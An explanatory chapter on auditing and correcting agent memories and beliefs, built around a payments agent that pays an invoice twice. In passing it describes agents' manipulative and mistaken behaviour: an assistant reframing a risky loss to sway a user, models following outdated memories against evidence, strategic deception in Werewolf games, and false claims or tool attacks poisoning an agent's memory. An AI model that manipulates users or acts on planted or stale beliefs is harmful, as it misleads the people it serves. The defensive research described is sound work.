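*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an audit as reconstructing a decision from records. The auditor should be able to determine what the agent knew, what it retrieved, why it acted, who authorised the action, and whether the same inputs would lead to the same action again.

| Evidence | What the harness should save | What it is for |
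|---|---|---|
| Context | The full text of the request to the model | Checking whether "paid" was in it |
| Retrieved records | The text, version and date of each record | Identifying "unpaid" as Monday's line |
| Tool outputs | The text exactly as it arrived | Checking whether the ledger returned anything about the invoice |
| Model | Its version and sampling settings | Running the same decision again |
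| Action | The payment request, the bank's response and the resulting change | Confirming that the money left the account |

The harness assembles every context, so it can also save each one. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing framework, TRACE, that saves the context before each model call and logs how the harness selects, inserts and changes each memory. TRACE also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, because the model behind a name can change.

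The record of an agent's action needs as much care as the record of its beliefs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a command can report an error after it has changed something. For example, a payment request might time out after the bank has sent the money, and a log that contained only "error" would mislead the auditor.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how much the organisation of such files matters. A language model audited 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, the auditor found all the requested evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. With the same files unsorted, it found 43.2% of the evidence and could replay none. However, the replays reused a proposal that the original model had written and reran only the ordinary code around it, so they do not show that the model would write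 the same proposal again.

### Why a snapshot or a summary is not enough

A snapshot of the belief store shows what an agent could have retrieved at one moment, but the store may have changed by the time an auditor opens it a month later. *Springdrift* (2026) solves this by keeping the agent's files under version control, so an auditor can restore the store as it was on Friday and compare it with Thursday's version. The auditor still needs the saved context to see which line about invoice 4417 reached the model.

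The snapshot may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) compared the memory pages that commercial assistants show their users with what the assistants revealed in conversation. When asked specific questions, the assistants revealed an average of 21.2% more stored personal details than their memory pages displayed.

Summaries of tool outputs cause a different problem, because several outputs can have the same summary. Suppose the log for another invoice contains the line "Checked ledger, invoice open". The ledger might have returned "open" or "open, hold until credit note arrives". If the agent paid, that was reasonable in the first case and a serious mistake in the second, and the auditor can't tell which happened. If the harness gave the model the full output at one step and a summary at the next, the log should contain both.

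Some systems save a hash of each tool output, which is a short code computed from the text. *ContextNest* (2026) does this, and also saves the version number and date of every document an agent opens. A hash lets an auditor confirm that a copy of the ledger output is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost output from its hash. Full outputs take up space and may contain confidential data, which are good reasons not to keep everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends weighing these drawbacks against the ability to reproduce a decision.

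Finally, the auditor needs each record's provenance: its source, its date and the steps that produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends linking every stored memory to the observation or tool call behind it, to later revisions, and to the decisions that used it. In the systems it surveys, these links come mainly from tools outside the memory system and do not last beyond the session. The payments agent would lose the link between Monday's ledger output and Friday's payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that without provenance an auditor can inspect only what the memory store contains now.

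### An audit of 1,080 games

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, logged most of this evidence and compared agents' actions with their recorded beliefs. Their agents, all using deepseek-chat, played 1,080 games of Werewolf. Each game has nine players, three of whom are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six form the good side: a seer, who can check one player's identity each night; a witch, who can save a victim or poison someone; a hunter, who may shoot a player upon dying; and three villagers. During the day, the players talk and vote on whom to remove. The good side wins by eliminating all the werewolves, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the remaining players.

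Ordinary code builds each agent's context and leaves out anything that player should not know. A separate program maintains the beliefs. For each agent, it keeps a probability for every role that each other player might have, and updates it after events such as votes, deaths and accusations. The main version uses the rule

logit(p′) = logit(p) + w × d × s

where p is the old probability, p′ is the new one, and logit is the same log-odds function that Smolin and Wilder used. The factor w is the weight of this type of event, d is the direction in which it points, and s is the credibility of the player it came from. The program saves every update with the event that caused it.

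The paper does not give values for these factors, so the following numbers are invented. A villager knows that three of the other eight players are werewolves and starts with p = 37.5% for player 5, which is a logit of −0.51. Player 3 then claims to be the seer and accuses player 5. If w is 1.5, d is 1 and s is 0.8, the program adds 1.2. The new logit is 0.69, so the probability rises to 67%. If the villager had trusted player 3 much less, with s at 0.2, it would have risen only to 45%. (The program may then rescale the probabilities of player 5's possible roles so that they add up to 1.)

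An auditor can trace the jump to 67% back to one accusation and three numbers. The belief is therefore easy to explain, but it may not be accurate, because the researchers chose the factors by hand and did not calibrate the results.

In some games, the agents acted without seeing any beliefs. In others, their context included a summary of the beliefs, such as the top suspects, and an instruction to treat it as a subjective signal. The match rate in the table is the share of relevant decisions in which an agent's target was the top suspect in its belief record.

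| Condition | Games | Good side won | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beliefs shown | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Beliefs shown to everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Shown to the good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Shown to the werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| Shown to everyone, simpler update rule | 120 | 33.3% | 20.1% |
| Agents follow beliefs only when confident | 80 | 41.2% | 25.0% |
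| Stronger instruction to follow beliefs | 80 | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Shown to everyone, more games run at once | 100 | 30.0% | 28.4% |

The first two conditions used the same 200 random seeds. With beliefs shown, the good side won 58 games that it had lost without them and lost 21 that it had won. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. But the last row of the table repeats the second condition with more games running in parallel, and there the good side won only 30.0% of 100 games. Chance could explain the drop in a sample that small, but the true benefit may well be smaller than 18.5 points.

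### More wins, but few matching actions

Agents chose their top suspect only about a fifth of the time, and the good side won more often when only the werewolves had beliefs than when only the good side did. This suggests that the beliefs did not help by identifying werewolves, since we would then expect agents to act on them often and the good side to gain most from having them.

The difference between those two conditions, 31.3% against 25.3%, could easily be due to chance with 150 games each. It is more puzzling that giving beliefs to the werewolves alone raised their opponents' win rate by about 11 points compared with the games without beliefs. That increase is harder to attribute to chance, although Gao and colleagues treat these smaller tests as exploratory.

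One possible explanation is that the summary was a poor fit for werewolves. They already know their teammates, and a list of top suspects consists mostly of those teammates. The summary might have distracted them or made them more likely to give each other away. This would also explain much of the low match rate, because a werewolf normally has no reason to vote against a teammate. When only the good side had beliefs, the match rate was 37.0%.

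The good side's beliefs were also weak. When only the good side had beliefs, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for guessing. In those beliefs, the average probability of being a werewolf was only about 4 points higher for real werewolves than for other players. Across both camps, the top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but that figure is inflated because werewolves know their teammates.

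Gao and colleagues consider the match rate a lower bound on how much the agents used their beliefs, because a belief might also narrow the choice to two players or make an agent speak more cautiously. But some matches may be coincidences, since an agent that has followed the discussion may vote for the top suspect without using the belief summary. The program could have tracked beliefs during games where agents did not see them, and the match rate in those games would show how often this happens, but the paper does not report it.

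The witch's behaviour changed most clearly. Without beliefs, she used her poison in 29 of 200 games and hit her own side 22 times. With beliefs, she used it in 11 games and hit her own side four times. She therefore poisoned seven werewolves in both conditions but made 18 fewer mistakes with beliefs. Even if each avoided mistake had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about half of the good side's 37 extra wins.

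Gao and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the content of the beliefs, largely because of their baseline. For the games without beliefs, they kept a prompt designed around beliefs, which may have made the agents play worse than a prompt written for a game without them. The belief summary might also have helped regardless of its content, as the text seemed to do in Zhao and colleagues' experiments when they replaced an agent's lessons with symbols. Gao and colleagues propose two further tests, one with a prompt that never mentions beliefs and one in which the agents receive shuffled beliefs. If shuffled beliefs raised the win rate just as much, the content could not be the cause.

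### When an action disagrees with a belief

Gao and colleagues call it a deviation when an agent's choice differs from the one its recorded belief suggests. They distinguish three kinds, which also apply to the payments agent:

| Deviation | Example in Werewolf | Example in payments |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A villager ignores strong evidence against a werewolf and votes for someone else without a clear reason | The agent pays an invoice that it has correctly recorded as "paid" |
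| Justified | The belief is weak, and something in the discussion points to a better suspect | The record is "unpaid", but the agent skips the payment because the ledger shows "paid" |
| Strategic | A werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent | The agent offers a supplier 900 euros although it has recorded that the company would pay 1,000 |

Disagreement is therefore a reason to examine a decision, not evidence that the decision was wrong. To tell the three apart, an auditor needs to know what else was in the context, what the agent was trying to achieve and what was actually true. What was true is often known only later, and a good result does not prove that the choice was sensible, since a villager might ignore a strong belief for no reason and still happen to vote for a werewolf.

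The study does not show how common each kind of deviation is, because nobody labelled them. An automatic count would also miss some. A werewolf that votes against a teammate may well have that teammate as the top suspect in its own belief record, so the vote would count as a match.

How much a deviation matters also depends on how strongly the agent favored one option. If an agent puts its three top suspects at 40%, 38% and 37%, a vote for the second is, by its own estimate, almost as likely to be right as a vote for the first. If the figures are 80%, 20% and 20%, voting for the second needs an explanation.

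Gao and colleagues tested whether agents should follow their beliefs more closely by giving them a stronger instruction to follow the top recommendation. The match rate rose only from 25.0% to 28.0%, and the good side won 29 of 80 games instead of 33. They rejected the change because it brought no reliable benefit, and they suggest that the beliefs were often too weak to be worth enforcing. Rejecting it was sensible, but the test provides little evidence about the effect of forced agreement, because the agents largely failed to comply. The difference of four wins could also be due to chance.

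If the harness had forced the payments agent to follow its outdated record on Thursday, the company would have paid twice, even though the agent's payments would have matched its records.

### Explaining the whole run

The comparison so far has been between one action and one belief. But Friday's payment began with a record on Monday and went wrong in a search four days later. For reasons like this, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explanations of agents have to cover the whole system.

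They point out that an error may not cause a visible failure until several steps later. A mistake at step t might limit the agent's reasoning at t + 2, affect its choice of tool at t + 4 and cause a failure at t + 7. An explanation of the last step would correctly show that the agent paid because of "unpaid", but not why the newer line was missing. Zhu and colleagues note that existing methods reveal little about which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

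They also argue that explanations of separate parts are hard to combine. One method might highlight the words that most affected the model's output, while a log lists the tools it used, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. Dividing the credit mathematically does not solve this. SHAP, a popular method, measures how much a result changes when each part is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose an agent can pay invoices only if its search and payment tools both work. Each tool then gets half the credit, because neither achieves anything without the other. This split is the same for every payment, so it does not help an auditor find out which tool failed in a particular case.

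Zhu and colleagues argue for this but report no experiments. Chaduvula and colleagues provide some evidence. They collected complete logs of an agent doing 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings. A second model, GPT-5, then checked each log for six kinds of fault without being told whether the agent had succeeded.

The fault most closely linked to failure was inconsistent state tracking, where the agent's account of the situation no longer fits the facts, as when "unpaid" stays in the store after someone has paid. GPT-5 found it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 49%, which is the relative difference. The absolute difference is 36 points.)

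These percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22, so at least some of the figures are wrong. The link may also not be causal, since a difficult task could make an agent both lose track of the situation and fail. In a second set of 33 web tasks, the fault was about equally common in failed and successful runs, but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

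Reading a full log can show where a particular run went wrong, which is its main advantage. Chaduvula and colleagues also applied SHAP to the six fault labels. SHAP ranked state tracking among the most important labels across all runs, but could not locate the mistake in any single run. They recommend keeping each explanation with its evidence and the results of checks such as replays. This still depends on a complete log, and a model that reads the log can misjudge it.

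### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but much less than an auditor would need to examine Friday's payment. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after its release. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. It does not mention prompts, retrieved memories or beliefs.

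These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 19 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, normally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

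An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III areas, so an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness could well be covered. Its provider would still have to decide whether to log full contexts.

### Auditing the second payment

With a complete log, the auditor can start from Friday's payment and work backwards.

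| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Check the bank statement and the saved payment request | The agent requested the payment and the money left the account | Why the agent requested it |
| Read the context for that call | The model received "unpaid" but not "paid" | Whether "unpaid" caused the payment |
| Restore Friday's store and check the search log | The newer line was in the store, but the search left it out | Whether the model would have acted on the newer line |
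| Trace "unpaid" to its source | The ledger supported the record on Monday | Whether the record was still true on Friday |
| Compare the payment with the record | The agent acted as "unpaid" would suggest | Whether it would have acted differently without that record |
| Rerun the call many times, with the payment tool disconnected | How often this context leads to a payment | Which part of the context is responsible |
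| Change "unpaid" to "paid" and rerun it | How much the record affects the decision in this context | How the model processes the record internally |
| Ask the agent why it paid | A possible reason to test | The actual reason |

An auditor can test whether a record influences a decision by changing the record, which works best one change at a time. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with logs of past actions and their scores. One test swaps scores between actions, and another moves intact action-score pairs to new positions, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of its position in the log. An auditor with access to the model's weights could also probe the model's activations for the invoice's status.

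If the agent pays in 19 of 20 reruns with "unpaid" and in only one of 20 with "paid", the auditor can conclude that the record was largely responsible for the payment. To test whether a better search would have prevented it, the auditor can add Thursday's line to the saved context alongside Monday's and rerun the call. If the agent now usually skips the payment, a better search would probably have prevented it. If the agent still pays, the search was not the only problem.

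The reruns might also fail to reproduce the payment. If the agent pays in none of 20 reruns, the chance of a payment in that context is probably below 14%. Friday's payment could have been a rare outcome, or the provider could have changed the model since then. The saved version name may show that the model has changed, but if the provider no longer offers the old version, the auditor can't test which explanation is right.

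## Correcting beliefs that are held in more than one place

Suppose the auditor concludes that Monday's line, "Invoice 4417: unpaid", caused the second payment. To prevent a third, the finance manager deletes that line and leaves "Invoice 4417: paid" in the store. The agent may still pay again, because the old claim can also exist elsewhere.

### Where the old claim can survive

| Copy | Example | What removes it |
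|---|---|---|
| History | Monday's ledger output, "open", earlier in the same conversation | Starting a new session, or having the harness delete or mark the old output |
| Running summary | "Outstanding: 4417, 4420 and 4431" | Rewriting the summary from corrected sources |
| Another record | A supplier note, "two invoices overdue" | Finding and correcting every record that came from the first one |
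| Plan | "Friday: pay 4417, 4420 and 4431" | Making the plan again |
| Outside system | A payment scheduled at the bank | Cancelling the payment |

Deleting the line changes only b, the belief record. Monday's ledger output remains in the history h, and the supplier note may still reach the model among the other retrieved records r. Searching the agent's files for "4417" would find the plan but not the supplier note, and searching for "unpaid" would find neither. The order of the repairs also matters, because if the harness rewrites the summary while Monday's ledger output is still in the history, the new summary may list invoice 4417 as outstanding again. The agent may also restore the deleted line after reading its old plan.

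Errors often spread like this in multi-agent systems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the original error through 95 failed runs. In 85 of them, the error reached more than one part of the system, typically when one agent passed a false belief to another that acted on it. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

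The complete lack of successful corrections is not very surprising, because the study covered only failed runs and Claude looked for errors whose consequences reached the failure. An error that the agents had fully corrected would hardly ever appear. The study is more useful for showing how corrections fail. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the original error within one step of it. However, the decisive mistake and the original error are defined slightly differently, and the researchers have not yet had people annotate the runs by the same rules as Claude.

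Claude judged that resetting the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error. A reset also leaves outside systems unchanged. For example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would remove its belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep the wrong name.

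### Storing the reasons for a belief

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief, so that withdrawing one belief also withdraws those that depend on it.

The program labels every belief "in" or "out". A reason lists beliefs that must be in, and it can also list beliefs that must be out. A belief is in if at least one of its reasons holds. The payments agent's reasons might look like this:

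| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| 4417 is unpaid | The ledger showed 4417 as open on Monday | Someone has paid 4417 since |
| Pay 4417 on Friday | 4417 is unpaid, and the manager wants open invoices paid | – |
| The company owes the supplier money | 4417 is unpaid | – |
| The company owes the supplier money (second reason) | 4420 is unpaid | – |

When the clerk's payment enters the system, the program marks "4417 is unpaid" and the plan to pay it as out. "The company owes the supplier money" stays in because invoice 4420 still supports it. The program keeps the beliefs that are out, along with their reasons, so it can restore both the belief and the plan without deriving them again if the bank returns the payment.

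Truth maintenance can revise only beliefs whose reasons the program has stored. A language model writing a summary does not normally record which earlier statement each sentence came from. Truth maintenance also changes only the program's own data, so Monday's ledger output would stay in the model's context unless the harness removed it.

### What a revised store guarantees

The AGM theory of belief revision takes a more abstract approach. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it its name, published it in 1985. It consists of rules, called postulates, that any rational change of belief should satisfy. The success postulate requires that after someone revises a set of beliefs K with a new statement A, the result contains A:

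A ∈ K * A

If K is the agent's store and A is "Invoice 4417 is paid", the finance manager's correction satisfies this postulate. But the postulate applies only to the store. The agent's actions come from π(a | c; θ), where c also includes the history and other records, so a correction can satisfy the postulate and barely change what the agent does. Suppose the agent would have paid the invoice in 90% of runs before the correction and still pays it in 85% afterwards, because Friday's plan is in its history. A comparable requirement for the agent's behaviour would be that, after the correction, it pays about as often as it would have if the mistake had never entered its context.

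*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to a memory system called Kumiho. Kumiho stores every version of a record permanently and uses movable tags, such as "current", to mark the versions that count as beliefs. To correct a record, the system writes a new version, links it to the one it replaces and moves the tag. Ordinary searches leave out versions without a tag, but a person can still inspect them.

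In Park's main example, a designer's assistant has recorded that a user prefers warm tones, so it has chosen an earth-tone palette. The user then says they prefer cool tones. Kumiho moves the tag to the new preference, and a separate operation follows the stored links and reports that the palette depended on the old one. Unlike Doyle's program, Kumiho does not withdraw the palette, which is sensible because the palette may still be suitable. But until someone revises it, the store contains both "cool tones" and "earth-tone palette".

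Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five basic AGM postulates, including success, and two further postulates about removing beliefs. Whether it satisfies two more AGM postulates remains open. It violates another, recovery, by design. Recovery requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost in the removal. Kumiho replaces whole versions, so the agent has to copy any unchanged details into the new one. If the agent corrected an invoice's status without copying the payment terms, it could lose them.

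The proof of the success postulate is simple, because the new version contains the correction and the tag points to it. Some of the other claims are less secure. Kumiho's logic treats all basic statements as independent, so "prefers warm tones" and "prefers cool tones" do not contradict each other. The vacuity postulate, one of the five, requires a store to keep all its old beliefs if the new one contradicts none of them. In the example, Kumiho drops "warm tones". The user wants this, but it violates the postulate as stated.

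Because of the same simplification, Kumiho's store still counts as consistent when duplicate items conflict, such as one containing "4417: paid" and another containing "4417: unpaid". By Park's definitions, an old version also remains one of the agent's beliefs if it keeps a tag. In another of Park's examples, a tag called "initial" still points to the first version of a software decision after two later versions have replaced it.

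Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's tests of the postulates, but these tests cover operations on the store and not the agent's later decisions. Another experiment shows why the difference matters. On 401 questions that depended on a remembered detail without mentioning it, Kumiho found the right memory 395 times, yet 27 answers were wrong. At least 21 of the wrong answers therefore came from a model that had the right memory in its context. (When the benchmark's developers repeated the test, accuracy fell from 93.3% to the mid-80s.)

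### When the old and new versions are both in the context

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, measured how often outdated or irrelevant memories affect a model's answers. They call the problem memory-induced sycophancy, because the model follows something the user once said instead of newer information or better evidence. In three of the benchmark's five kinds of task, the model should not let a memory decide the answer, because the question is purely factual, the memory applies to a different situation, or stronger evidence contradicts it. In the fourth, the user has changed their mind and the model should follow the newer preference. In the fifth, the memory is valid and the model should use it.

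The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help write conversations of about ten turns, in which the relevant facts and preferences came up naturally. Each memory system processed a conversation and then supplied memories for a final question that gave no hint about which ones to use. The table shows results for the tasks in which the user had changed their mind.

| Memory system and answering model | Cases with both versions in the context | Correct with both versions | Correct with only the new version |
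|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 24.1% | Too few cases |
| A-Mem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.1% | 73.3% | No cases |
| Mem0, Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 26.4% | 53.1% |
| Mem0, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 55.6% | 69.6% |

With Mem0, both models did worse when the old preference was in the context alongside the new one. The two columns cover different questions, some of which may have been harder, so this is not a controlled comparison. The stronger model did much better, but it still gave a wrong answer in about a quarter of cases with A-Mem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed an outdated preference in 16.3% of cases when it had the whole conversation, and in 22.0% to 48.6% with the seven memory systems.

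A model can recognise new information and still be influenced by an old memory. When one user asked for resources on Indian classical music theory, the model recommended suitable ones but also tied them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island rhythms, which did little harm. In another case, a user who generally preferred a program called Atlas now needed accurate summaries of financial reports, and the evidence favoured a program called Boreal. The model acknowledged that Boreal handled figures better but recommended Atlas anyway. These are individual examples, and the study does not report how often a model recognised the right information and then disregarded it.

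In almost every task with conflicting evidence, A-Mem supplied both the memory and the evidence. Qwen3-8B then answered correctly 25.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 82.5%. So a correction that reaches the context can still fail, and how often depends heavily on the model. However, most of the memories in the benchmark are preferences, and choosing between dated records of "paid" and "unpaid" may be easier for a model.

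Xiang and colleagues also tried telling the model not to let preferences override evidence. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 59.7% to 91.3% on the tasks with conflicting evidence. But it fell from 60.3% to 43.3% on tasks where it should have used the memory, so the instruction made it disregard good memories as well.

Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer mostly reduced accuracy. The researchers conclude that the question reinforces answers based on old memories, but their figures only partly support this. When Qwen3-8B had the whole conversation, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 27.8% to 11.1%. Its use of outdated preferences also fell, from 56.2% to 15.4%, so most of its new errors must have had another cause.

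### Limiting updates by the reliability of their source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, presents Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. This leaves less room for duplicates within the store, because "paid" and "unpaid" share one entry. How far a new observation moves the probabilities depends on its reliability:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

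A firmly worded email therefore can't earn more trust than Nous gives to email in general. If a fact has only two possible values, each observation changes the odds of the value it supports as follows:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

Suppose the store records a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that invoice 4417 is paid. If the ledger shows "paid" and has a reliability of 0.95, the odds rise by a factor of 19 and the probability becomes 68%. If the clerk instead reports the payment by email, with a reliability of 0.3, the probability falls to about 5%. The formula treats any source with a reliability below 0.5 as more likely wrong than right, so a true correction from such a source can make the agent more confident in its mistake.

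This property also protects the store against attackers, because repeating a false claim through an untrusted channel does not help them. In Singh's simulations, 50 false statements from a source with a trust level of 0.2 never overturned a belief supported by four trusted statements, but they always did in a system that kept the latest value. The limit on trust was essential because, when Singh's program judged statements by wording alone, it gave confidently worded false ones an average reliability of 0.96.

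The protection lowered accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source with a trust level of 0.3. It also failed completely when a false claim passed through a trusted tool, unless the system traced the claim back to its original source. Singh simulated that tracing but has not built it, and set the trust levels by hand. In a small demonstration with a coding assistant, a false claim from the web always changed the assistant's answers when it used an ordinary memory system, but never when it used Nous. The demonstration tested the assistant's answers as well as its store, but Nous still has no control over copies in the history or in a plan.

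### Checking a belief before acting on it

Another repair checks the facts behind an action just before the agent carries it out, without changing the memory store. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can give the right answer for both.

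Their system, AMV-Guard, works as a gate between the agent's decision and the action. It lists the facts that the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and decides whether to proceed, run a check or decline. In a simple case with one fact and a check that is always right, the expected costs are

proceed: pθ

decline: κ

check first: c + pκ

where p is the chance that the stored fact is wrong, θ is the loss from acting on a wrong fact, κ is the cost of declining, and c is the cost of the check. The last line includes pκ because the agent declines if the check shows that the fact is wrong. Suppose p is 10%, κ is 20 euros and c is 1 euro, so that checking first costs 3 euros on average. If a duplicate payment would lose the company 10 euros, proceeding costs only 1 euro on average and the agent should just pay. If it would lose 1,000 euros, proceeding costs 100 euros on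 average and the agent should check.

The researchers tested the gate, AMV-Guard, in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone and messaging tools, after changing facts that the agent had stored. Without a gate, agents carried out harmful actions in 66.7% of the cases that the gate could assess. Running every available check reduced this to 23.7%, and AMV-Guard reduced it to zero. A simpler version that did not adapt its checks after each result also reached zero, but AMV-Guard's checks used 33.9% fewer resources. When the researchers also counted errors in planning or in understanding the request, 7.0% of all runs with AMV-Guard still caused harm.

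In AppWorld, where the researchers transferred only the part that decides whether to check, the gate reduced harmful actions from 18.9% to 7.9%. But it also reduced the share of completed tasks from 35.5% to 28.0%.

This approach deals with surviving copies better than editing the store does. The payment of invoice 4417 depends on the invoice being open, and the gate can check that in the ledger whether the payments agent proposes the payment because of a plan, a summary or an old ledger output. But the gate checks only the facts it has listed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover one it has missed. The old copies also remain, so the agent may propose the same payment again next week.

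### Screening every change of belief

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer for beliefs that would screen every update. Each belief would have a strength, a level of uncertainty, a link to its evidence, a rating for its source and a score for how easily someone could manipulate it. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject an update that made a large change with little evidence and seemed to exploit the belief's vulnerability to manipulation. In one example, a user questions a risky financial decision, and an AI assistant describes the possible loss as an investment in the user's identity. The firewall would reject the update because the new description gives no evidence that the risk is smaller.

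When a summary, a plan and a supplier note all repeat Monday's ledger output, they can look like three independent pieces of evidence. For groups of agents, Li and colleagues propose giving agreement less weight when the sources are not independent or appear to be coordinating. The same idea could work for copies within one agent if the system knows where each copy came from.

Most of this design is still a proposal. In the paper's simulations, manipulation succeeded less often with the new layer, but the researchers chose the rules for how the simulated beliefs change, so the results mainly illustrate the idea. They did test a prototype of the firewall. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memories, it reduced how often agents used the attacker's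 tool from 6.5% to zero. Neither result shows whether an agent stops acting on an old belief after someone corrects it.

Li and colleagues discuss several objections. Agents without a separate belief layer already do well on many tests of strategic reasoning, so the added complexity may bring little benefit. Turning everything into written beliefs could introduce errors that accumulate, and the firewall could block legitimate messages, as filters for harmful speech sometimes block harmless messages written in dialect. They answer that the layer is for situations where uncertainty and accountability matter, and that it should limit weakly supported updates without guessing at anyone's intentions. They also warn that a system that estimates how easily a user's beliefs could change would threaten the user's privacy, and that a company could use those estimates to influence people.

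| Repair | When it acts | Evidence so far | Main weakness for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous | When the store changes | Simulations and a small demonstration | Can block true corrections from sources with low trust |
| AMV-Guard | Before an action | Tests in two simulated environments | Leaves the old copies in place and can miss a fact |
| Belief layer of Li and colleagues | When a belief changes | A prototype of the firewall; the full design is a proposal | No test of whether corrections change later actions |

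### Testing a correction

The finance manager can read the store to confirm that the record is now marked "paid". To find out whether the agent will act on it, she has to repeat Friday's request with the payment tool disconnected. She can take the wording of the request from the log of the original decision, but the harness has to assemble a new context from the corrected store, because the saved context still contains the old line. She should also repeat the request in each situation where a copy of the old line might survive.

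| How to repeat the request | Where to look first if the agent still tries to pay |
|---|---|
| In a new session | Other records and saved plans |
| In the original session | The history |
| In the original session, after the harness has summarised it | The summary |
| By telling the agent to continue with its plan | The plan |

The manager should run each request many times. If the agent never tries to pay in 60 runs, the chance of a payment in that situation is probably below 5%. She should also vary the wording, since "settle everything we owe this supplier" may retrieve different records from "pay invoice 4417", and include an invoice that really is open. If the agent no longer pays that one either, the correction has made it too cautious, as the instruction in MemSyco-Bench did.

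Some of the runs should take place without access to the ledger. An agent that checks the ledger before every payment will skip invoice 4417 even if an old copy of "unpaid" is still in its context, and the mistake may return the first time the ledger is unavailable.
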